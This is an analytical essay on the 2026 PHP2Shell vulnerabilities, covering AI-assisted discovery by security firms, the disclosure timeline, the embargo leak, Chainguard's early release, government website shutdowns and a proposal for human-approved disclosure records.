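PHP runs on 70% of websites, so the title of Wiz's post exaggerates when it refers to 70% of the Internet. Some of these websites were also easier to attack than others. The danger was greatest where PHP ran inside the Apache web server through the mod_php module, because the attack there did not depend on the website's own code. With PHP-FPM, another common setup, the Foundation confirmed attacks that went through the application's code. The day after the release, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency considered the flaws harder to exploit than expected, as Constantin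 (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

### A problem PHP's developers already knew about

People noticed the underlying problem long before any AI model did. The researcher Stefan Esser found a remotely exploitable flaw in PHP's memory limit in 2004, according to *php2shell*, an account by Calif, the security firm that first reported the danger in 2026. In 2020 someone reported that running out of memory could stop PHP from cleaning up temporary files, but the report attracted little attention.

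The security firm Quarkslab audited PHP in 2024. The Foundation says one of its contracted developers found the first signs of the memory-limit flaw while fixing another issue from that audit. The developers could imagine an exploit but saw no concrete way to carry it out, and they had other problems whose effects were clear.

The PHP security team drafted several competing fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash a server, or required changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on which of these drawbacks to accept, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action after the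 audit. This is slightly unfair to the developers, although their unfinished attempts did not make users safer.

Calif gives a simpler explanation, that the bug stayed unfixed because nobody had proved it exploitable. This fits the Foundation's account quite well. Breaking other people's software to remove a danger is hard to justify when the danger may be only theoretical, and much easier to justify once someone has a working attack.

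### How Calif came to audit PHP

OpenAI launched Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, in May 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* describes it as a response to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. By October OpenAI had committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources. That is ten times the usage credits Anthropic announced for Glasswing in April, but the sums are not directly comparable because each is based on the price of the company's own services.

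Patch the Planet is the part of Daybreak for open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced it on 22 June as a joint effort with the security firm Trail of Bits. Engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, review the findings themselves and help maintainers fix them. OpenAI wanted the programme to reduce the burden on maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week its engineers worked with 19 projects, found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues. The first round included curl, Python and Go.

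Glasswing's partners mostly search their own systems, while Patch the Planet sends outside specialists to projects that may lack the staff to do their own searches. It also pays for some of the work after discovery, which is where open-source projects have struggled most.

Calif and the Foundation give somewhat different accounts of how the PHP audit started. The Foundation says it got PHP into the programme. Calif says OpenAI invited it to take part and it picked PHP as a high-impact target. It also says Esser, who by then worked for Calif, put it in touch with Volker Dusch of the Foundation. Either way, the Foundation had agreed to the audit before it began on 30 July. The maintainers therefore knew who was looking at their code and why, which must have made the eventual report easier to trust than one from a stranger.

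### Three reports in thirteen days

Most of the dates below come from the Foundation. Calif gives the date of its own discovery, and the report of an attempted attack on 17 October comes from an Amazon statement that *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit | −12 |
| 1 August | Calif finds the first route to an exploit | −10 |
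| 11 August | Calif reports the flaw, and OpenAI separately reports the same root cause | 0 |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack PHP | 13 |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more ways to attack PHP | 38 |
| 17 October | Date of an attempted attack that Amazon later identified | 67 |
| 20 October | The PHP team announces the coming release, without details | 70 |
| 21 October | The PHP team releases the fixes | 71 |

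Calif's first route worked against WordPress. The firm kept looking for better ones and found two more, which gave it reliable attacks on both mod_php and PHP-FPM.

The companies credit the discoveries differently. OpenAI attributes one critical flaw to Calif and says that Wiz independently found both. Calif credits itself, OpenAI and Wiz with both flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP team's advisory also credits all three. The Foundation gives the clearest timeline, in which Calif and OpenAI came first, on the same day, and Wiz followed 13 days later.

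OpenAI funded Calif's audit, and Calif used an OpenAI model, so their reports on the same day are weak evidence that unconnected researchers would also find the flaw. Wiz's find is better evidence because Wiz worked separately, but it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool called Wiz Atlas, so Calif and Wiz had a model in common. One case can't establish a rate of rediscovery, especially a famous case in a target that many researchers had good reason to examine. It does show that a serious flaw in PHP could go unproved for years and then be found by several groups in less than a month.

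In the oss-security debate, Greg Dahlman suggested that the cost of finding a flaw should affect how maintainers handle it. That cost is hard to judge for this flaw. Calif used only generally available models, so money and access were not much of an obstacle. But it also had Esser, who had studied this part of PHP for over twenty years, and an attacker without that experience might have asked the wrong questions. Wiz managed without him, however, so his knowledge helped a lot but was not essential.

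### What the models did and what people did

Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because it believed every major laboratory had already searched PHP extensively with AI. Earlier in the year, the Foundation and Alpha-Omega, an open-source security effort, had scanned the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Even so, the memory problem became the team's top priority only after the August reports.

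Calif attributes its success to asking questions based on Esser's earlier findings. In May, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) described another old PHP flaw that Calif had found by pairing AI models with human experts, and announced that Esser was joining the firm. Ryan A. later reported the August flaw. Calif considers knowledge of PHP's history more important than the choice of model, and said that no model could yet find "all bugs" from simple prompts.

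The sequence of events supports Calif's claim that its expertise matters, though a security firm has an obvious interest in saying so. Other people had already run strong models over PHP, and Calif found its first route to an exploit within days of trying more specific questions. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been better at this task than the models others had used, and one case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

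The models seem to have mattered most in turning a known weakness into a working attack. Wiz had to chain several flaws together and adapt the exploit to each target's memory layout, which took a lot of repeated testing and debugging. Its researchers say that AI let them develop and adapt exploits for several applications in hours, and that this work is close to the limit of what human researchers could practically do alone. In 2024, PHP's developers had suspected the problem but, without this kind of exploit work, could not show what it allowed.

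OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI could catch flaws of this size before criminals did. That is fair as far as the exploits go, but a developer had noticed the problem two years earlier. If the security team had agreed on a fix then, the models might have found nothing to exploit.

The Foundation used AI to check incoming reports and to group those with the same cause. It also used Daybreak Red, an OpenAI tool, to validate reports and exploits. People made each decision and worked on every patch. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, says that no report gets a verdict until a member of the team has read it and tried to reproduce it. Following this rule took a lot of work. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVE records and had to examine over 100 other reports that were wrong, duplicated earlier ones or described something it could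 not reproduce.

### How the participants divided the work

The PHP security team wrote the fixes and controlled the release. Daubois describes the team as independent of the Foundation and made up of community members and Foundation-funded developers. The Foundation supplied paid staff, some of whom had joined only recently, and its separate Ecosystem Security Team helped sort reports and coordinate. From 11 August, everyone at the Foundation who worked on security treated the problem as their top priority, eventually working through weekends and around the clock. The Foundation says it could not have put several people on the work full time without its sponsors' money.

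*PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Nearly every request to a PHP server passes through the affected parts, so an error in the fix could have broken many websites. The developers also had to settle the disagreement over compatibility that had delayed them since 2024.

Calif and Wiz looked for variants of the attack and helped check the patch. This was useful because the same kind of mistake appears in several places. Wiz's researchers describe four exploitable bugs, which PHP grouped under two CVE identifiers, and say that other variants exist, probably including some that nobody has recorded.

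OpenAI says it led the coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies. In its account of 21 October, also titled *Patch the Planet*, it credits PHP's maintainers with leading the fixes and the release, and says its own teams, Wiz, Cloudflare and others contributed research, technical support and coordination. Google owns Wiz, built one of the models Wiz used, and helped prepare protections for customers.

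Someone had to coordinate the disclosure, which involved 14 parties, counting the PHP security team, the Foundation, OpenAI, Calif, Wiz and the nine companies that Wiz thanks by name. By CERT/CC's formula, that makes 91 possible lines of communication. OpenAI took a leading part, but unlike CERT/CC it was not neutral, because it had funded the audit, reported the flaw itself and stood to gain publicity for Daybreak. It also had staff and contacts that a small team of volunteers and contractors lacked, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it put its own interests ahead of the maintainers'. But a company in that position will sometimes have to choose between fixing a flaw quietly and publicizing its work, and maintainers may prefer a coordinator that doesn't face that choice.

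### Early warning to hosting and security companies

Wiz's researchers thank Automattic, Akamai, AWS, Cloudflare, Fastly, Google, Imperva, Microsoft, Vercel and "many others" for preparing guidance and ready-made mitigations for customers who could not install the patch immediately.

| Companies | Position | What early warning lets such a company do |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai, Cloudflare, Fastly, Imperva | Carry or filter web traffic for other people's sites | Block recognisable attacks before they reach a server |
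| AWS, Google, Microsoft | Run large clouds and also sell filtering | Prepare filters, protect the services they manage and advise customers who run their own servers |
| Automattic, Vercel | Host websites | Protect many sites at once through their own systems |

The last column describes what each kind of company can generally do, though not every company necessarily did all of it. Cloudflare prepared rules for its web application firewall, which filters requests to customers' sites. Wiz prepared products that let its customers find vulnerable servers, detect attempted attacks and automatically stop suspicious processes.

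It is harder to establish when companies were warned. OpenAI wrote on 21 October that its coalition had been working for the past two months, so a company could have heard through it from about late August. Some may have heard much later. A filtering company can write and test a rule within days if it has an accurate description of the attack, so it gains relatively little from two months' warning. A hosting company mainly needs a finished version of PHP to test and install, which did not exist for most of that period. Telling both kinds of company late would therefore have harmed them little and reduced the risk of a leak. The one good reason to tell filtering companies earlier is so that they have rules ready if attackers find the flaw before the fix is finished.

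The filters could not replace the fix, because the flaws had other variants and requests that reach PHP through a website's own code may look different from one site to the next. Tsai quotes a PHP core developer, Gina Peter Banyard, who told people looking for a workaround that the only mitigation was to upgrade. The Hacker News also reports the PHP team's position that only updating fully protects a server. The filters helped mainly by giving administrators more time to update.

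Filters may have been more useful to people who could not update. The PHP team released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but the flaws went back to 5.4. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers run outdated versions. Unless someone else adapted the fix for such a server, its owner had to do a major upgrade, take the site offline or rely on a filter.

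### Who chose the recipients, and who had to wait

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the PHP case to draw up a five-stage plan for handling future flaws, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. OpenAI's general policy already leaves the publication date largely to maintainers. PHP's maintainers therefore probably had the final say over who was warned first. But OpenAI and Wiz probably influenced the choice, since they worked with many of the companies that could help, and the PHP team may not have known whom to call at each one.

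The list favours companies that protect large numbers of other people's websites, which is sensible if every extra recipient adds some risk. As a result, a site's early protection depended on its supplier. A small shop behind one of the named companies could have a filter on the day of the release without knowing that anything was wrong, while a similar shop on an independent host with no filtering was unprotected until its host installed the update.

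It is unclear how many smaller hosts had advance notice. The team behind Laravel, a popular set of tools for building PHP applications, said on 20 October that it was working directly with the PHP Foundation to get patched versions into its hosting services as quickly as possible (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). Laravel may have known for some time or may have contacted the Foundation that day.

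Everyone else learned on 20 October, when the PHP team publicly announced that fixes for two critical flaws would arrive at 14:00 UTC the next day and encouraged all users to prepare. The team did not identify the flaws or the affected versions. It had planned to disclose them on 22 October but brought the date forward after details leaked on the 20th, so ordinary administrators probably had less than 24 hours' warning. Earlier public notice might have helped them arrange staff and list their servers, but it would also have given attackers more time to search PHP for critical flaws.

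According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had installed. Answering these questions didn't require knowing about the flaws, so a company could have done it months earlier. Warning hosting companies early is valuable partly because they already know the answers for all their customers.

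Manufacturers that build PHP into their products also had work to do. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 22 October, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat had published advisories, while other vendors were still checking their products. This suggests that an advance-warning list of cloud, hosting and filtering companies can miss people whose equipment contains PHP. It doesn't show which vendors had advance notice, since even a vendor with a week's warning may need longer to check a large range of products.

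### The 71 days

The PHP team released its fixes on 21 October, 71 days after the first report on 11 August. The table shows when several standard disclosure windows would have ended. A window counted from Wiz's report ends 13 days later than one counted from Calif's.

| Window | Counted from Calif's report | Compared with the release | Counted from Wiz's report | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
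| 30 days | 10 September | 41 days before | 23 September | 28 days before |
| 45 days | 25 September | 26 days before | 8 October | 13 days before |
| 60 days | 10 October | 11 days before | 23 October | 2 days after |
| 90 days | 9 November | 19 days after | 22 November | 32 days after |

The fix would have met a 90-day deadline comfortably, even though the problem was unusually hard and the team had to coordinate with many companies. If a finder had published after 30 days and the maintainers had worked no faster, attackers could have read about the flaw 41 days before users had a fix. A 14-day extension of the kind Anthropic offers would have shortened that gap to 27 days. When several people find the same flaw, the one with the earliest deadline can set the date for all of them. Under a 60-day rule, Wiz could have waited for the release, but Calif would have had to publish before it.

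These dates are hypothetical. OpenAI normally sets no deadline, and Google and Anthropic announced their 30-day windows in November, after the case was over. A finder following Anthropic's policy might also have negotiated more time because so many systems depend on PHP.

The comparison doesn't show that PHP's maintainers needed 71 days. Some of the delay since 2024 arose because the team could not agree on which drawback to accept, and a firm deadline might have forced a decision. But several people were already working on the fix full time, so a deadline could not have made them try much harder. They had also been drafting solutions for two years, so maintainers who first heard of such a flaw in August might have needed considerably longer.

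A fix by 10 September would also have arrived before OpenAI reported further attacks on 18 September. These had the same root cause, so a good fix might have stopped them. But if the early fix had covered only the attacks known at the time, the team would have needed a second emergency release, and attackers could have studied the first in the meantime.

How much harm a shorter window would have done depends on how quickly outsiders would have found the flaw. The model applied earlier to Quillzip, in which everyone who rediscovers a flaw is counted as an attacker, gives a rough estimate.

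| Mean time to rediscovery | Expected exposure if secret until day 71 | If published on day 30, with the fix still on day 71 | Latest fix date at which publishing on day 30 does no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 12 days | 43 days | About day 40 |
| 30 days | 44 days | 52 days | About day 63 |

To make early publication worthwhile, the team would have had to finish in a little over half the time if rediscovery was slow, but save only about eight days if it was fast. The model overstates the danger of rediscovery, since Wiz found the flaw and reported it privately. It also overstates the danger of early publication, because attackers would have needed some time to build a working exploit even with a description, and the companies with filters could have blocked some attempts.

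The embargo may not have kept the flaw secret until the fix was released on day 71. According to Amazon's statement, someone attempted an attack on 17 October, day 67, four days before anyone could install the fix. The attacker may have found the flaw independently or learned of it from someone who knew, and the date alone doesn't show which.

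## The PHP flaws of 2026: the end of the embargo

The public first heard about the PHP flaws on Tuesday 20 October 2026, from a post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The poster cited a "reliable source" as saying that PHP had two critical flaws and that an announcement was planned for that Thursday. According to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026), the post later disappeared, but screenshots had already spread on X and Mastodon. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the poster has since said they didn't know of any restrictions on the information.

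That explanation is believable because the post got some details wrong. It gave the severity as 10.0 instead of 9.2 and put the announcement at 16:00 UTC on Thursday. watchTowr, a security firm that knew about the embargo, then confirmed that the flaws were real and gave the agreed time as 15:00 UTC. Someone copying from an embargo notice would probably have got both details right, so the information may have passed through several people first.

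Barnes reports that Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, later put the number of vendors working to the embargo at close to 100, far more than the 14 parties whose roles are public. A hundred parties have 4,950 possible lines of communication, and in the earlier example with invented figures, a group that size had a 63% chance of at least one leak. Many of the vendors probably joined late, which would have lowered the risk. Chainguard, for example, received the full details only on 17 October.

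### From the leak to the release

Most of the times below come from the PHP Foundation's account, partly as reported by Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers begin circulating on forums and social media. |
| Later that day | watchTowr confirms that the flaws are real. The PHP team announces a release for 14:00 the next day. |
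| About 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working against real targets. It deletes the video, but copies spread. |
| Evening and overnight | Dozens of government agencies issue warnings. |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software images that contain the fix. |
| By 13:46 | Government websites in Europe and elsewhere are offline. |
| 14:00 | Scheduled time for the emergency releases, PHP 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35 |

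The PHP team brought the release forward by 25 hours but did not publish the fix as soon as the news leaked. The project publishes source code, while most people install PHP through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or Docker Hub, a library of ready-made software images. The PHP Foundation thought an immediate release would have left many users with no easy way to update, since distributors were still packaging the fix.

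In its public notice, the team reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. At that point, only the existence of the flaws had leaked. Calif's video then revealed more. Under a rule like Red Hat's, which ends an embargo when details leak, the team might have published that night. It is unclear how many distributors had finished packages by then, and therefore whether publishing would have been better.

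### Switching websites off

Operators had few options that evening. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, advised organisations in *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) to find their PHP applications and prepare to patch them immediately. It advised those that could not do so to consider disconnecting internet-facing applications from public networks until they had a fix.

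Governments shut down websites before the scheduled release time, according to the Straits Times' *Government websites go dark as vulnerabilities in programming language send shudder* (2026). Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) reported that Finland suspended public online government services and Oxford City Council took its website down. The Netherlands switched off several central services, including DigiD, the login that residents use to deal with the government, and its cybersecurity agency took its own website offline. Canadian government websites also went offline, according to Washenko's *Government websites in the EU and Canada taken offline over PHP vulnerability* (2026). Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the total in the hundreds.

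These shutdowns were precautions and don't show that attackers had broken in. Some people thought the shutdowns went too far. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) cites the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which observed that many other countries had acted less drastically than the Netherlands. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted to what some people called "Black October".

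In hindsight, many sites could probably have stayed up until 14:00, since the Foundation had found no working exploit by then. But operators had to decide whether to go offline with only a 9.2 severity rating and no description of the flaws. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a researcher who warned that with AI, "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale". Operators who knew that the danger was greatest with mod_php could have switched off only the servers that used it, but the PHP team did not publish that information, or the settings that reduced the risk, until the release on Wednesday.

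Staying offline after 14:00 was easier to justify, because attackers could then study the fix. MoveTheNeedle.news took its site down on Wednesday and restored it after installing the update. An afternoon offline does fairly little harm to a news site. It is much more disruptive for a national login service, but a break-in there would also do much more damage.

### Attack tools made with AI

People began trying to reconstruct the attack before the release. Jake Knott, watchTowr's head of threat intelligence, told Greig that the firm was seeing attackers use various tools "vibecoded" with AI, meaning a model had written most of the code. None had succeeded yet, but Knott did not expect that to last long. Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, also reported emerging attacks.

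The Foundation thought Calif's video had sped up this work. Greig reports that it examined several of the tools that circulated on Tuesday evening and found none that worked. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, an interview with Barnes (2026), the Foundation's Volker Dusch says he checked several exploit screenshots from social media and found that the exploits worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP, not the standard Docker Hub image.

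As far as defenders could tell, nobody turned the public hints into a working attack in the 23 hours between the leak and the scheduled release. This is only moderately reassuring, because Chainguard says it managed something similar in a single night, and an attacker with a working exploit would have good reason to keep quiet, unlike people who post screenshots for attention.

### Chainguard's decision to ship early

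Chainguard, which runs the Athena coalition, had received the patch in advance so that its users could update when the embargo ended. It published fixed images 6 hours and 19 minutes before the scheduled release. Barnes summarises the explanation that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, posted on LinkedIn.

Lorenc says one of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the same issue using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. The next day it received the full details, confirmed that some of its findings matched, and helped test the fixes. By Tuesday night, Lorenc says, several other vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. After a video call with several researchers, he decided to ship the fixes.

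Lorenc gave three reasons: Chainguard had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, much about the coming fixes was already public, and there was evidence of active exploitation. He argued that coordinated-disclosure guidelines allow early release in that situation. He also pointed out that Chainguard had made the builds available to everyone, not just its customers, and he apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers.

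Chainguard's quick discovery is a cause for concern. The company already knew that PHP had something worth finding, so its rediscovery wasn't fully independent. But anyone who read the Hacker News post had a similar hint, and a capable attacker might have had an exploit by Wednesday morning. Madhavapeddy had a similar experience with cohttp, where a rough idea of the problem was enough for a model to find it. The risk of an early exploit is a good argument for the whole group to release earlier, but it doesn't explain why one company should release alone.

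Adermann, who says he wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that Lorenc had misrepresented what happened.

| Disputed point | Lorenc | Adermann and the Foundation | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation before release | Several vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild | People were probing and trying, but nobody had confirmed a working exploit | Several firms saw attempts, none of them known to have succeeded |
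| Notice | He immediately notified the group | Chainguard acted without any communication with the PHP team | Neither post gives the recipients or the time |
| Permission | Disclosure guidelines allow early release after exploitation | Chainguard decided unilaterally | The PHP team had publicly reserved that decision for itself |

The first dispute may be partly about what counts as "exploitation". Greig's report says watchTowr observed "in-the-wild exploitation" even though every attempt had failed. If vendors used the same phrase in the group's private Slack channel, Lorenc could have repeated their reports accurately, and Adermann could also have been right that no exploit worked. Anyone with access to the channel could help settle this by publishing the relevant messages.

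Later evidence supports a small part of Lorenc's case. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw exploitation attempts before the release, and that Amazon dated one to 17 October, before the leak. But Amazon was unsure whether such attempts would succeed against real systems. It also seems to have identified the 17 October attempt only afterwards, in which case the attempt could not have influenced Lorenc's decision.

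Barnes argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could survive, because someone is always probing. That is true of routine scanning. Attempts aimed at a particular secret flaw are more worrying, and CERT/CC's rules bar participants from starting a new embargo once anyone has observed attacks. The group therefore had good reason to reconsider on Tuesday night. Adermann says it did so repeatedly as new information arrived. Lorenc may have been right about the danger but wrong to overrule close to 100 other vendors, most of whom had no say.

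The timing also counts against Lorenc. 07:41 UTC was 3:41 a.m. on the US East Coast. If he decided on Tuesday night, US time, he may have had several hours to ask the PHP team for an earlier joint release. He has not said whether he asked.

### Why one early fix exposes everyone still waiting

Once Chainguard's images were public, attackers could compare them with the old version of PHP. The images contained compiled programs instead of source code, but Dusch pointed out that people can now turn even these into exploits much faster than before. The fix was large, so finding the important changes would have taken some work. Meanwhile, people who relied on Debian's packages could not install the fix.

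The extra risk fell most heavily on operators who updated promptly. Suppose one server updates at 14:00 and another updates a week later. Without the early images, attackers have no time to use the published fix against the first server and 168 hours to use it against the second. With the early images, they have about 6 hours against the first and 174 against the second, less the time they need to build an exploit. The early images therefore make little difference to the slow operator, but they can expose the prompt one to attack despite its immediate update.

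A rough calculation shows when shipping early could still reduce the total harm. Let s be the share of PHP servers that install the early build before 14:00, and let a be the chance that an attacker who already has an exploit would break into a given server in those hours. Let b be the extra chance of a break-in for each server still waiting, because the early build helps other attackers. Shipping early then reduces the expected number of break-ins only if

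s × a > (1 − s) × b

If 1% of servers install the build, b has to be less than about a hundredth of a. If a is 10%, an extra risk of 0.1 percentage points to everyone else would cancel the benefit. If 20% of servers install it, that limit rises to 2.5 percentage points. Chainguard improved the balance by making the builds public, but most organisations can't replace their usual supplier of PHP in six hours. And if nobody had a working exploit, as the Foundation believed, a was close to zero and there was almost no benefit to offset the risk.

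There is no public sign that anyone used Chainguard's images to build a working attack before 14:00. The company put other people at risk without asking them, but it may not have caused any harm. If others exclude Chainguard from the next embargo, that will be awkward for a company that sells early access to fixes, and its customers will lose early protection.

### What attackers did after the release

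Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote on 30 October that the world had largely averted mass website hacks. But five days later, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that a new PHP2Shell exploit that chained flaws together was ravaging servers.

Both descriptions can be right. Germany's cybersecurity agency had judged the flaws harder to exploit than expected, which would have given operators some extra days. Servers still not updated by November were exposed to attackers who had spent two weeks studying the fix.

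There were probably many of them. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) reported versions the project no longer supports, and only 85,000 (1.7%) reported the newest releases available before the emergency. Cisco's Talos security group estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

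These figures are hard to combine. Many servers don't reveal their version, so the unsupported share could be well above 15%. But distributors often add security fixes to old versions without changing the main version number, so an old number doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable. Dusch says the PHP team also helped coordinate fixes for versions it no longer supports, but owners who have ignored updates for years probably won't install these either.

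### The flaw that waited for a routine release

On 23 October the PHP team published an advisory about another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, in the feature that tracks upload progress. The team recommended switching the feature off until the next regular release, which anyone who had applied the temporary measures in Wednesday's advisory had already done. The Foundation said an attack required "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

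The team expected to fix the flaw in the updates of 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Users therefore knew about the flaw for 27 days before a fix, about as long as in the Quillzip example with a 30-day deadline. The wait seems reasonable because few servers were exposed and operators could protect them by changing one setting. Another emergency release would have forced every distributor to rush out updates for the second time within a week. The original flaws had no equally simple remedy, so publishing them early would have been much more dangerous.

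*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Dusch had warned in October that missing a single instance of the mistake would mean another release. For 29 days, anyone who studied the October patch could have noticed what it missed. The omission makes it harder to argue that the team should have finished much sooner than day 71, although a smaller first fix followed by planned additions might have worked.

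### What the PHP project changed

Ferreira's article pointed out that, according to the post-mortem, a small team of maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years. The Foundation had acknowledged this on the day of the release. The case also shows a gap in disclosure rules. The bug was discovered internally, so there was no outside finder with a deadline for publishing it. The same gap exists when a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in its own product.

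An outside deadline might not have helped in 2024, because nobody could yet show that the bug was exploitable. A finder with a weak report might have dropped the matter or published the bug as a minor fault.

The security team has begun changing its procedures to allow decisions by majority instead of consensus, and it now encourages compromises. This addresses the cause of the deadlock. Greig reports that the Foundation listed dozens of changes and expects a serious flaw with a stalled fix to reach its leadership "much sooner". A fixed limit, such as an automatic review after 60 days, would be easier to check.

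PHP also needs more money for developers, because better voting rules won't help much if only a few people understand the code well enough to vote. Dusch credited the work on the code to three developers whom the Foundation pays full time, Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub. That is very few for software this widely used, and the Foundation has asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for more developers.

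### A proposal for signed records and human approval

After the release, Knecht called for "a new shared playbook" for maintainers, researchers, providers and governments, according to Xinhua. The same month, *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) gave a detailed proposal for FedTrust-CVDv2, a system in which a person must approve each disclosure and software checks that the approval still matches the evidence.

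Each case has an evidence record that includes the exact software build, the steps for reproducing the flaw and the results of following them. The system hashes the record. A human reviewer then approves one action, such as sending a specific advisory to specific recipients before a given date. The approval lapses if anyone materially changes the evidence, the text or the list of recipients. An AI model may summarise evidence, suggest recipients and draft fixes, but it may not sign as a human or change an embargo.

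The software permits an action only if seven conditions all hold:

Permit = I ∧ E ∧ V ∧ H ∧ B ∧ F ∧ C

The symbol ∧ means "and". The participants must be eligible (I), the evidence in scope and up to date (E), and the checks strong enough for the action (V). A person must have approved the action (H). The approval must cover this exact text and audience (B), and nobody may have revoked it (F). The institutions involved must have met their own requirements (C), such as the rules for issuing CVE records.

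Separate organisations also repeat the attack. In the strict version, a test counts only if the attack works on the vulnerable build, a harmless control does not produce the same effect, and the attack fails on the fixed build. A private first report can go ahead before a fix exists. An emergency warning needs less evidence, but a person must still approve it.

Syed and Khan tested the approval rules on 675 artificial cases, 25 copies of each of 27 scenarios. One scenario was valid, and the other 26 each contained a single fault. The software accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected the other 650. When they removed the requirement for controlled tests, it wrongly accepted 75 cases, which covered three of the 26 kinds of fault. When they removed the check on the audience, it wrongly accepted one kind. Because Syed and Khan wrote both the rules and the faults, the results show that the software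 follows its rules but not that real disclosures would go better, and they don't claim otherwise.

PHP's maintainers did not use the system. Applied to the failures of October, it would have helped with some and not others.

| Failure | Likely effect of the proposal |
|---|---|
| An outsider heard about the flaws and posted the news | Little. Signed records of who received what might help trace the source. |
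| Calif published its video by mistake | It could have blocked the video only if Calif had sent its posts through the system. |
| People shared exploit demonstrations that did not work on normal copies of PHP | Good. A test on the exact standard build would have exposed them. |
| Participants disagreed about exploitation and about who received notice | Good. Signed, dated messages and test results would have answered much of this. |
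| Chainguard shipped early | It would have been clear that Chainguard had no approval, but the company could still have published. |
| The 2024 fix stalled | Almost none. The maintainers disagreed about side effects, not about evidence. |
| The October fix was incomplete | Some. Repeated tests would catch known attacks but could miss a new variant. |

The proposal is better at settling arguments afterwards than at preventing leaks. Anyone who legitimately has the patch can publish it through another channel, and Syed and Khan acknowledge that recipients can leak what they receive. Its restrictions on AI would not have prevented these failures either, since a person posted the rumour, Calif's staff released the video, and Lorenc chose to ship. Requiring human authority makes more sense as protection against future systems that send reports or publish advisories by themselves.

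The approvals could also cause delays when time is short. The PHP team had to change its release date within hours, and vendors were still joining the group days before the planned release. If every change to the recipient list cancelled earlier approvals, the designated signers might have had to sign again on Tuesday night. The exception for emergency warnings would help, but Syed and Khan have not yet measured how much work the system would create for reviewers.

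Maintainers could get much of the benefit from a simpler measure, a shared page that lists the disclosure date, everyone who has received the details, who can end the embargo, and whether failed attacks count as exploitation. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published in August, points out that a GitHub security advisory has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so maintainers and finders have to track the timetable themselves. Chainguard could still have ignored a shared page, but it would have left Lorenc and Adermann with much less to disagree about.

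## The server firmware flaw found by both Google and Anthropic

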